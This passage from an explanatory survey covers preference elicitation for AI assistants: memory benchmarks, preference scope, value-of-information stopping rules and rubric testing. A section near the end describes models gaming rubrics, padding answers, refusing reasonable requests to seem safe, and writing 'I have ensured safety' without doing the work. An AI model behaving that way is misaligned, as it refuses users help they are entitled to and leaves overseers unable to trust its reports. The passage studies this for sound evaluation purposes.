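In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of memory helps. They created 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as ending with the main points. Each user worked through 20 problems, one per session, in each of five subjects, from mathematics to medicine. After each session, the assistant wrote down what it had learned about the user. The table gives averages for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024.

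| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| Corrections by the user per session | 2.98 | 1.96 |
| Length of conversation | 16.0 turns | 14.5 turns |

Most of the reduction in corrections came within the first five sessions. The gains were this large partly because the study's simulated users were designed to ignore helpful answers that broke their preferences until the assistant corrected itself. Mehri and colleagues note that real people may get some use from such answers.

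The paper also reports a study in which 19 people took on a set of preferences for three sessions. By the third session, people who wrote code needed a median of 6 turns with memory and 10 without. People who switched between writing, mathematics and code needed 4 with memory and 8 without. Even so, participants found that personalisation worked less well when the subject changed. This problem could not appear in the main experiment, because each simulated user had the same preferences in every subject, so whatever the assistant learned in one subject also applied in the others.

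### When a valid preference should give way

In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a stored preference is still true but shouldn't decide the answer. They built 1,227 pairs of situations around 45 preferences. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market stall. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-service urn in the second. The preference and the wording of the request are the same in both.

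Each model received the two situations separately, along with the preference and 15 other memories. In one version of the test it chose among four replies, and in the other it wrote its own. It succeeded on a pair only if it used the preference in the situation where it fitted, ignored it in the other, and did what the user asked in both. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Choosing a reply: both right | Writing a reply: both right | Writing a reply: used the preference both times |
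|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two versions use different scoring rules, so the first two columns aren't strictly comparable. But even on the pairs where a model chose both replies correctly, it used the preference in both of its own answers at least 71.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and have her coffee elsewhere later.

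A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with that advice. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another model checked them, so no user decided that the preference should give way. Two people who checked 200 revised pairs agreed on whether the preference applied 99.25% of the time, but they were judging somebody else's preference. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, which can be a sensible way to handle doubt about scope. So the low success rates probably overstate how often real users would be unhappy, but they still show that models rarely drop a stored preference once they start writing.

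A stricter instruction explaining that a preference can be true without applying helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra's success rate when writing replies rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing replies, seven of the eight models also became less likely to use the preference where it applied.

Filtering memories by topic doesn't help. When Lu and colleagues had a program check whether each preference was relevant to the request, it marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. A rule about budget tables, for example, is relevant to every summary with a budget, but the assistant needs to know whether the rule was meant for this summary.

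### Overreach and lost information

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, included scope as one of five tests of assistants with memory. In one of their examples, a user who likes concise writing needs a detailed team report. They measured how often the assistant answered correctly and how often it wrongly followed the stored preference, which they call sycophancy. In the table, "Full dialogue" means the model read all the earlier conversations. The other rows are memory systems that store and retrieve parts of them.

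| Memory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, correct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, followed preference | Qwen3-8B, correct | Qwen3-8B, followed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 79.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% | 24.7% |
| A-Mem | 83.0% | 15.0% | 53.1% | 35.0% |
| Mem0 | 28.0% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 27.0% |
| SuperMemory | 74.3% | 19.0% | 34.7% | 57.0% |

An assistant can score low on a test of scope for reasons other than stretching a preference too far. SuperMemory with Qwen3-8B, a small model, clearly did overreach, since its correct answers fell by half and it followed the preference more than twice as often. Mem0's results with DeepSeek look worse, with correct answers down 51 points, but the share that followed the preference rose by only 4. At least half of its answers were wrong for some other reason, perhaps because the system had not kept or retrieved the details of the current task.

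Xiang and colleagues also tried telling DeepSeek to use memories only when appropriate. With the full dialogue, this improved its answers by 31.6 points in cases where a memory conflicted with evidence. But in cases where it should have used the user's preferences, every system they tried did 13 to 21 points worse. Asking "Are you sure?" made answers worse on average in all four setups.

### Work habits at home

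The models in *PairPref* were given the preference and only had to judge whether it applied. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied assistants that first had to learn preferences from how users reacted, including that some held only at work or only at home. Their four simulated users have the habits of characters from two American television comedies, with names and places changed. Each user has 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as whether it asks before acting. Of the 56 combinations of user and preference, 18 differ between work and personal life.

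Each assistant had 99 sessions with a user over four months of simulated time. The users never named a preference directly. Li and colleagues then tested whether the assistant chose the right behaviour in new sessions. The figures are averages over four language models.

| Memory | Right choice | Right both at work and at home, where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% |
| Notes in a file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% |
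| Three systems that search past sessions | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% |
| Told the right behaviour | nearly 100% | 99.5% |

The file of notes helped the assistants learn what users wanted, but not in which contexts they wanted it. In 26.9% of the pairs of contexts where a user wanted different behaviour, an assistant with this file used the behaviour from one context in the other. For example, one user asked the assistant in a personal session to work on one task at a time. The assistant recorded this as a general rule, and when the user later corrected it at work, it recorded the correction as a minor exception. Three of the four models then kept to one task at a time at work, where the user wanted related tasks organised together.

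The second column covers only 18 pairs, so the fall from 21.8% to 14.4% is a difference of little more than one pair. It is safer to conclude that the notes didn't help the assistants tell the contexts apart than that they made things worse.

The three search systems failed because they looked for past messages that resembled the current one, and so found sessions on the same subject. In a sample of tests, their results included a usable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. If a user complained about an unwanted reminder while planning a trip, a search for messages about invoices won't find the complaint. An assistant should therefore store a correction under the situations it applies to, as well as under the subject of the conversation.

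### Choosing which mistake to risk

Every way of limiting a criterion makes some mistake more likely.

| Remedy | What the assistant does after the kettle | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow by default | Leaves out the table only in summaries very like this one | The officer has to repeat the correction |
| Ask about scope | Asks whether she means small grants, the treasurer or both | She guesses about cases she hasn't considered |
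| Store the case and the reason | Keeps the kettle summary with her remark that one row tells the treasurer nothing | The assistant relies on a reason that wasn't the real one |
| Set an expiry date | Stops using the rule after six months | A good rule lapses, or an outdated one lasts until the date |

Whether to apply a rule narrowly depends on what each mistake costs. If the assistant wrongly keeps a budget table, the officer sees it and deletes it, which might take a minute. If it wrongly leaves one out, nothing on the page shows that anything is missing. A trustee may have to ask for the figures at the meeting, and the delay might cost ten minutes. Let *p* be the probability that the rule covers the new summary. Leaving the table out costs 10 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, and including it costs *p* minutes. Leaving it out is cheaper only when

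10 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

A rule that removes something should therefore start with a narrow scope. A rule that adds something harmless can start with a wider one, because the officer will see when it applies too broadly.

If a question takes her ten seconds, asking takes less of her time on average than guessing whenever *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.98. She may not have an answer, though. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* reports that experts' answers become speculative when they have no experience of similar cases. It is better to wait until a real application raises the question. The same paper proposes that a system warn its user when a new case falls outside the range of earlier cases that reached the same rule. If all the requests that led the assistant to leave out a table were for single payments, the first request for a ten-year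 grant would trigger a question.

Storing the original case makes such comparisons possible, and the dated version record described earlier already contains the draft and the officer's reason. The criteria in Feedback-to-Rubrics also specify when they apply and what they don't cover. Mehri and colleagues found some support for keeping such detail. Their assistants' notes sometimes led to better results than a plain list of the user's true preferences, apparently because the notes also included when a preference applied and how to satisfy it. But a reason can sound more general than the officer intended. For example, "One row tells the treasurer nothing" could lead a model to drop every short table. The reason should therefore help the assistant decide when to ask, but shouldn't widen the rule by itself.

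A stored scope also has to affect what the assistant writes. Since the models in *PairPref* were better at choosing than at writing, the assistant could decide which criteria apply before it starts a summary, then give the model only those. Nobody seems to have tested this for written criteria. However, when Lu and colleagues removed the memories, the models' answers matched the user's preference far less often, so leaving a criterion out should at least keep the model from applying it where it doesn't belong.

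An expiry date limits how long a criterion applies. The other remedies do this only if the officer mentions a time limit. Dates are easy to set but usually arbitrary. If the treasurer doesn't need tables because the accounts arrive separately, the rule should last as long as they keep arriving that way. When the officer's reason includes such a condition, the assistant should record it and check whether it still holds. When the reason includes no such condition, the assistant can use a date as a reminder to show the officer one summary with the table and one without. Deleting the rule automatically would only make her write "leave out the budget table" again.

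## How can one tell that enough has been elicited?

Each question or draft the assistant sends takes some of the grants officer's time, and after a while most of them change nothing in the summaries she receives. Decision theorists have a rule for when to stop, based on the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision would turn out on average if the decision-maker first had the answer to a question. Under this rule, the assistant should continue until no remaining question or draft is worth the user's time and effort.

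*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model assistants. Let *b* be the assistant's beliefs about what the user wants, and *V*(*b*) the expected value of the best action under those beliefs. A question leads to each possible answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and that answer changes the beliefs to *b*ᵧ. Then

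value of the question = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*),

and the assistant acts as soon as no question is worth more than its cost.

Suppose the assistant has 20 summaries to write for the next meeting and is 70% sure that the officer wants each one to list the project's other funders. If it guesses wrong, she will spend two minutes correcting each summary, or 40 minutes in all. She can instead spend three minutes comparing a draft that has the list with one that doesn't, and her verdict has a 90% chance of matching what she wants.

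| Her verdict | Chance of this verdict | Probability she wants the list | Best choice | Expected correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.70 | Include | 12 minutes |
| Prefers the draft with the list | 0.66 | 0.95 | Include | 1.8 minutes |
| Prefers the draft without it | 0.34 | 0.21 | Leave out | 8.2 minutes |

The expected correction time after a verdict is 0.66 × 1.8 + 0.34 × 8.2 = 4 minutes. The comparison therefore saves 8 minutes and takes 3, so it is worth making.

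Whether a second comparison is worthwhile depends on the first verdict. If she preferred the draft with the list, the assistant would include the list whatever she said next, so it has no reason to ask again. If she preferred the draft without it, a second comparison would save 4.2 minutes on average, so the assistant should show her another pair. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a shortcut for yes-or-no questions. The assistant should ask only if its own chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold: the time the question takes divided by the time a mistake wastes, plus the chance that the user's answer is wrong. Here the threshold is 3/40 + 0.10 = 0.175. The assistant's chance of being wrong is 0.30 at the start, 0.05 after a verdict for the list and 0.21 after a verdict against it.

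The method used by Dong and colleagues looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too soon when no single answer would change the choice but two together would. That makes no difference in this example because, after a verdict for the list, two more comparisons would take at least 3 minutes and save about 1.1.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. In one set of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty for each question was 0.05 points. But when the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an assistant would have scored by asking nothing. The method relies on the language model's own probability estimates, which were less accurate for illnesses than for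 animals.

The experiments also penalized every question equally, but the officer's time is worth more on the morning of a trustees' meeting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may compete for one person's attention. An assistant that looks up an answer in the foundation's files leaves the officer free to help with something else.

### Noticing that an answer would change nothing

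An assistant can follow this rule only if it can tell whether the preferences it knows are enough to settle what to do. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) found that models often fail to notice when the preferences are not enough. The study gave four models lists of ranked preferences and asked questions about them, including some that the lists could not answer. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, and in several settings they got almost none right.

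Many of the errors came from the models' unstated assumptions. Given a ranking of single items, all four models almost always judged a bundle by its best item, even when that meant preferring a single item to a bundle of 20. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro spot unanswerable questions about partial rankings, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option for answerable ones too.

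Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* and found a different problem. In one of their tasks, a group is choosing a flat, and the model doesn't know how one person ranks two of the flats. If the same flat is best under either ranking, the model should choose it. If the best flat depends on the ranking, the model should ask. If no flat meets the group's requirements, asking about preferences can't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

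GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. It already had enough information to act in 303 of the 321 tasks it got wrong, as did Claude Sonnet 5 in 468 of its 551. Both models usually recognised when they had to ask or propose a change, but they also asked or proposed changes when they didn't need to.

Li and colleagues then varied how the prompt described the required answer on 2,160 of the tasks. One version spelled out each field of the answer. Another also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. A "full answer" in the table must have both the right kind of response and acceptable content.

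| Prompt | Astra, decision | Astra, full answer | Claude, decision | Claude, full answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro, decision | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 50.8% | 85.7% | 32.2% | 92.1% | 50.8% |
| Required fields | 94.6% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 87.1% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Fields and evidence | 97.6% | 97.5% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The jump in full answers is partly an artefact, because the original prompts didn't always specify the format the automatic checker needed. In the larger set, Astra correctly decided to change the requirements 720 times, but the checker rejected all 720 answers because they left out a required field. The smaller rise in correct decisions is more interesting because it shows that the form of the answer affected the choice itself. The officer's assistant could use this by writing down, before it asks her a question, what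 it would do after each possible reply. If the plans are the same, it can drop the question.

Both studies gave the models a list of every option and every relevant kind of preference. An assistant working on an open-ended task usually has no such list, and it can't work out the value of a question it hasn't considered.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The assistant can use the faults it has already seen to estimate how likely it is to meet a kind no one has noticed yet, such as a summary that names the children who attend a project. This method is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea. For example, if the officer has rejected 30 randomly chosen summaries, each for one main fault, the assistant can apply the estimate to those 30 faults.

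| Fault | Summaries |
|---|---|
| Praise repeated as fact | 9 |
| Sum missing or hard to find | 6 |
| Risks too vague | 5 |
| Unexplained jargon | 4 |
| Six other faults, once each | 6 |

Whichever of the 30 failures had arrived last, it would have revealed a new type of fault only if it was one of the six whose type occurs once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is therefore about 6/30, or 20%. If one summary in ten fails, the next summary has about a 2% chance of showing a new type of fault.

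The 20% estimate is rough because it is based on only 30 failures, and a true figure of 10% or 35% wouldn't be surprising. It also doesn't show how many types of failure remain or how serious they are. One fairly common type or 50 rare ones could account for the same 20%.

The method assumes that the failures are independent and come from the same source as future ones. If all 30 summaries were for sports clubs, the estimate is of little use for a hospice. It also assumes that the assistant stays the same while the officer collects failures. If it corrects each fault as soon as she reports it, no fault will occur twice and the estimate will approach 100%, even though the summaries are improving. The count also depends on how she sorts the faults. Splitting "unexplained jargon" into medical, legal and accounting terms could turn one type that occurred four times into several that occurred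 once or twice.

After enough revisions, the officer may find no failures. By the *rule of three*, if a random sample of *n* outputs contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Sixty summaries without a failure therefore give a bound of about 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 summaries would be only 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The actual rate may be much lower, but she would need about 300 summaries without a failure to put the bound at 1%.

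This rule also depends on a random, independent sample. Sixty summaries that consist of ten versions for each of six applications may be little better than six separate ones, and six clean results give a bound of 39%. The 5% bound also depends on the officer noticing every fault. If she notices only 60% of them, it rises to about 8%. And if the assistant revises its rubric after every failure and tests again until a sample comes out clean, the rubric is more likely to pass by luck. Angluin's formula, described earlier, corrects for this by requiring 37 matching verdicts where the rule of three would require 30, and about seven more for each new attempt.

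Neither method can detect a requirement that the officer hasn't yet formed. She could accept 60 summaries that lack a paragraph on risks because she has never seen one that includes it. Those acceptances would show that the assistant meets her current standard, but the first summary to discuss risks might change that standard.

### Choosing which outputs to inspect

Both estimates need random samples, but reading random outputs is a slow way to find faults once most outputs are good. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011), in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, tested whether a program could direct people to its own mistakes. Their tool, WYSIWYT/ML, worked with a program that sorted messages into four topics, such as cars and religion. The program sorted about 85% of messages correctly, so each set of 200 contained about 30 mistakes.

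Forty-eight people without computer science training had ten minutes per set to find a program's mistakes in sorting messages by topic. Everyone tried three versions that recommended messages to check and one that gave no advice. One mistake that was particularly hard to find was a short request for information about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, a religious group, that the program had filed under computers with high confidence.

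| Messages the tool recommended | Average mistakes found | People who found the hard mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Those the program was least sure about | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
| Those least like its training examples | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Those with the fewest informative words | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |
| None | 6.5 | – |

Checking the cases the program was uncertain about found the most mistakes overall, but it did badly on the hard case because the program was confidently wrong about it. The method that looked for informative words ranked the message as a top priority because the message contained no such words.

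The advice may not explain the whole improvement, because the three advising versions also copied each verdict to similar messages and the fourth did not. On average, 55 actions by the user covered 117 messages this way. The copied approvals were right 92% of the time, but the copied rejections only 19%. If the same holds for summaries, the assistant can treat a draft similar to an accepted one as probably fine, but shouldn't assume that a draft similar to a rejected one is bad.

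The study is old, and sorting messages by topic is much simpler than judging prose, but the findings still support inspecting a mixture of outputs. The officer might read 20 summaries: ten chosen at random, five that the assistant is unsure about, and five unlike anything she has judged. Only the random ten should count towards the failure rate. The other ten are chosen to find problems, so counting them could make the assistant look worse than it is, and finding few problems among them would prove little about ordinary summaries.

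### Testing a rubric on held-out verdicts

A rubric can fit every verdict it was based on and still be wrong about the next one. The usual check is to hold some verdicts out before anyone writes the rubric, then test whether the rubric predicts them. Suppose the officer has judged 40 such summaries, accepting 32 and rejecting 8.

| | Rubric passes it | Rubric fails it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted it | 30 | 2 |
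| She rejected it | 4 | 4 |

The rubric matches 34 of her 40 verdicts, or 85%, but a rubric that passed every summary would match 32. This one passes half the summaries she rejected, which is probably the result she cares about most, and the overall figure doesn't show it. That figure is also imprecise, since a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 93%. If she would repeat only 85% of her own verdicts on a second reading, there may be little room to improve the rubric.

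The held-out summaries should be as different from the earlier ones as next month's will be. If one draft of an application is in the earlier set and another is held out, the test is too easy. Holding out the most recent verdicts avoids this and also shows whether the officer's criteria have changed. Once the assistant has used a held-out verdict to repair the rubric, that verdict can no longer be used to test it, and the officer has to supply new ones.

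### When the assistant writes for the rubric

A rubric that passes this test can still fail once a system optimizes for it. Suppose one draft in 100 has a fault that earns a very high score, such as an invented but dramatic risk. A held-out set of 40 drafts has a 67% chance of containing no such draft, so the test will probably miss the problem. If the assistant then writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault. That draft will probably score highest, so most of the drafts she receives could have the fault.

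Training a model on a rubric can have the same effect. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews methods that score each answer on several criteria, combine the scores, often as a weighted sum, and train the model to raise the total. It describes three ways a model can satisfy a rubric's wording but not its purpose. The model can pad answers to look complete, satisfy one criterion at the expense of another (for instance, by refusing reasonable requests to be safe), or repeat the rubric's language, as in "I have ensured safety", without doing the work. Overtraining with Constitutional AI, an early method that trains models on written principles, produced stock phrases and overly harsh replies.

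Shan and Shao consider it well established that optimising too hard for a score can make results worse, but their account of how models exploit the wording of rubrics is their own synthesis of earlier work. They also suggest training on several wordings of a rubric at once, so that a trick that works on one may fail on another, though they say this still needs testing.

They propose a way to detect when the meaning of a criterion drifts during training. Researchers would keep a fixed set of answers, score them at the start and again later, and compare the two sets of scores. If *s*₀ and *s*ₜ are the scores a criterion gives at the start and at step *t*, then

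drift = 1 − correlation(*s*ₜ, *s*₀).

This would reveal a change in how the grader applies the criterion, but not a trick that appears only in new answers. If the grader never changes, neither do its scores for the fixed answers, so the measure stays at zero however badly the model behaves. The officer therefore needs to judge some of the summaries the assistant produces after optimisation, without seeing their rubric scores. This applies even without training, because an assistant that redrafts a summary until it passes is also selecting for the rubric's weaknesses.

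### What simulated users can and cannot settle

Nobody can calculate what share of a real user's requirements the assistant has found, because nobody has the full list. A simulated user comes with a full list, so researchers can measure how much an assistant has missed. They can also repeat the same conversation thousands of times with one detail changed. Narasimhan and Narasimhan did this in their book benchmark by varying only when the user revealed each requirement.

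The results can still depend on the program that simulates the user. Narasimhan and Narasimhan usually used a program that followed fixed rules. When each of two language models simulated the user instead, the DeepSeek assistant's success rate fell by 10.2 points with one and 7.4 with the other, mostly on tasks where it had to ask for the requirements. These simulated users disclosed everything they were allowed to in about half the trials, compared with 85% for the rule-based one. DeepSeek still beat GPT-6.1 Sol with every simulated user, so the ranking of those two assistants was more reliable than their exact scores.

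Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customers. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% of the time with the models.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all their details at once and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small test on 50 tasks, instructions based on these findings made one model more human in some respects but less realistic overall.

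People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They considered the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures, and at best partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. An assistant that meets every requirement on an experimenter's list may therefore leave people dissatisfied.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks from τ-bench. The simulated users made the assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

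Simulated users are good for finding mechanical failures, such as forgetting to ask about style or recommending a book without proposing it first. An assistant that makes these mistakes with a cooperative simulated user will probably make them with people too. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

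Research on whether an assistant has elicited enough needs human participants from the start. A simulated user tires of questions only as quickly as its designers decide, so it can't be used to measure how much a question burdens a person. It also can't form a requirement that its designers didn't give it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user must answer "That is irrelevant" whenever the background information doesn't cover a question. A real officer asked about risks for the first time might say that she had never thought about them and ask to see an example.

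The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were also pursuing assigned goals, taken from τ-bench's task instructions. A study of when to stop would have to let people bring their own work. Researchers could stop asking questions at a random point, have each person use the result, and ask them a month later what they had to correct and whether another question would have been worth their time.
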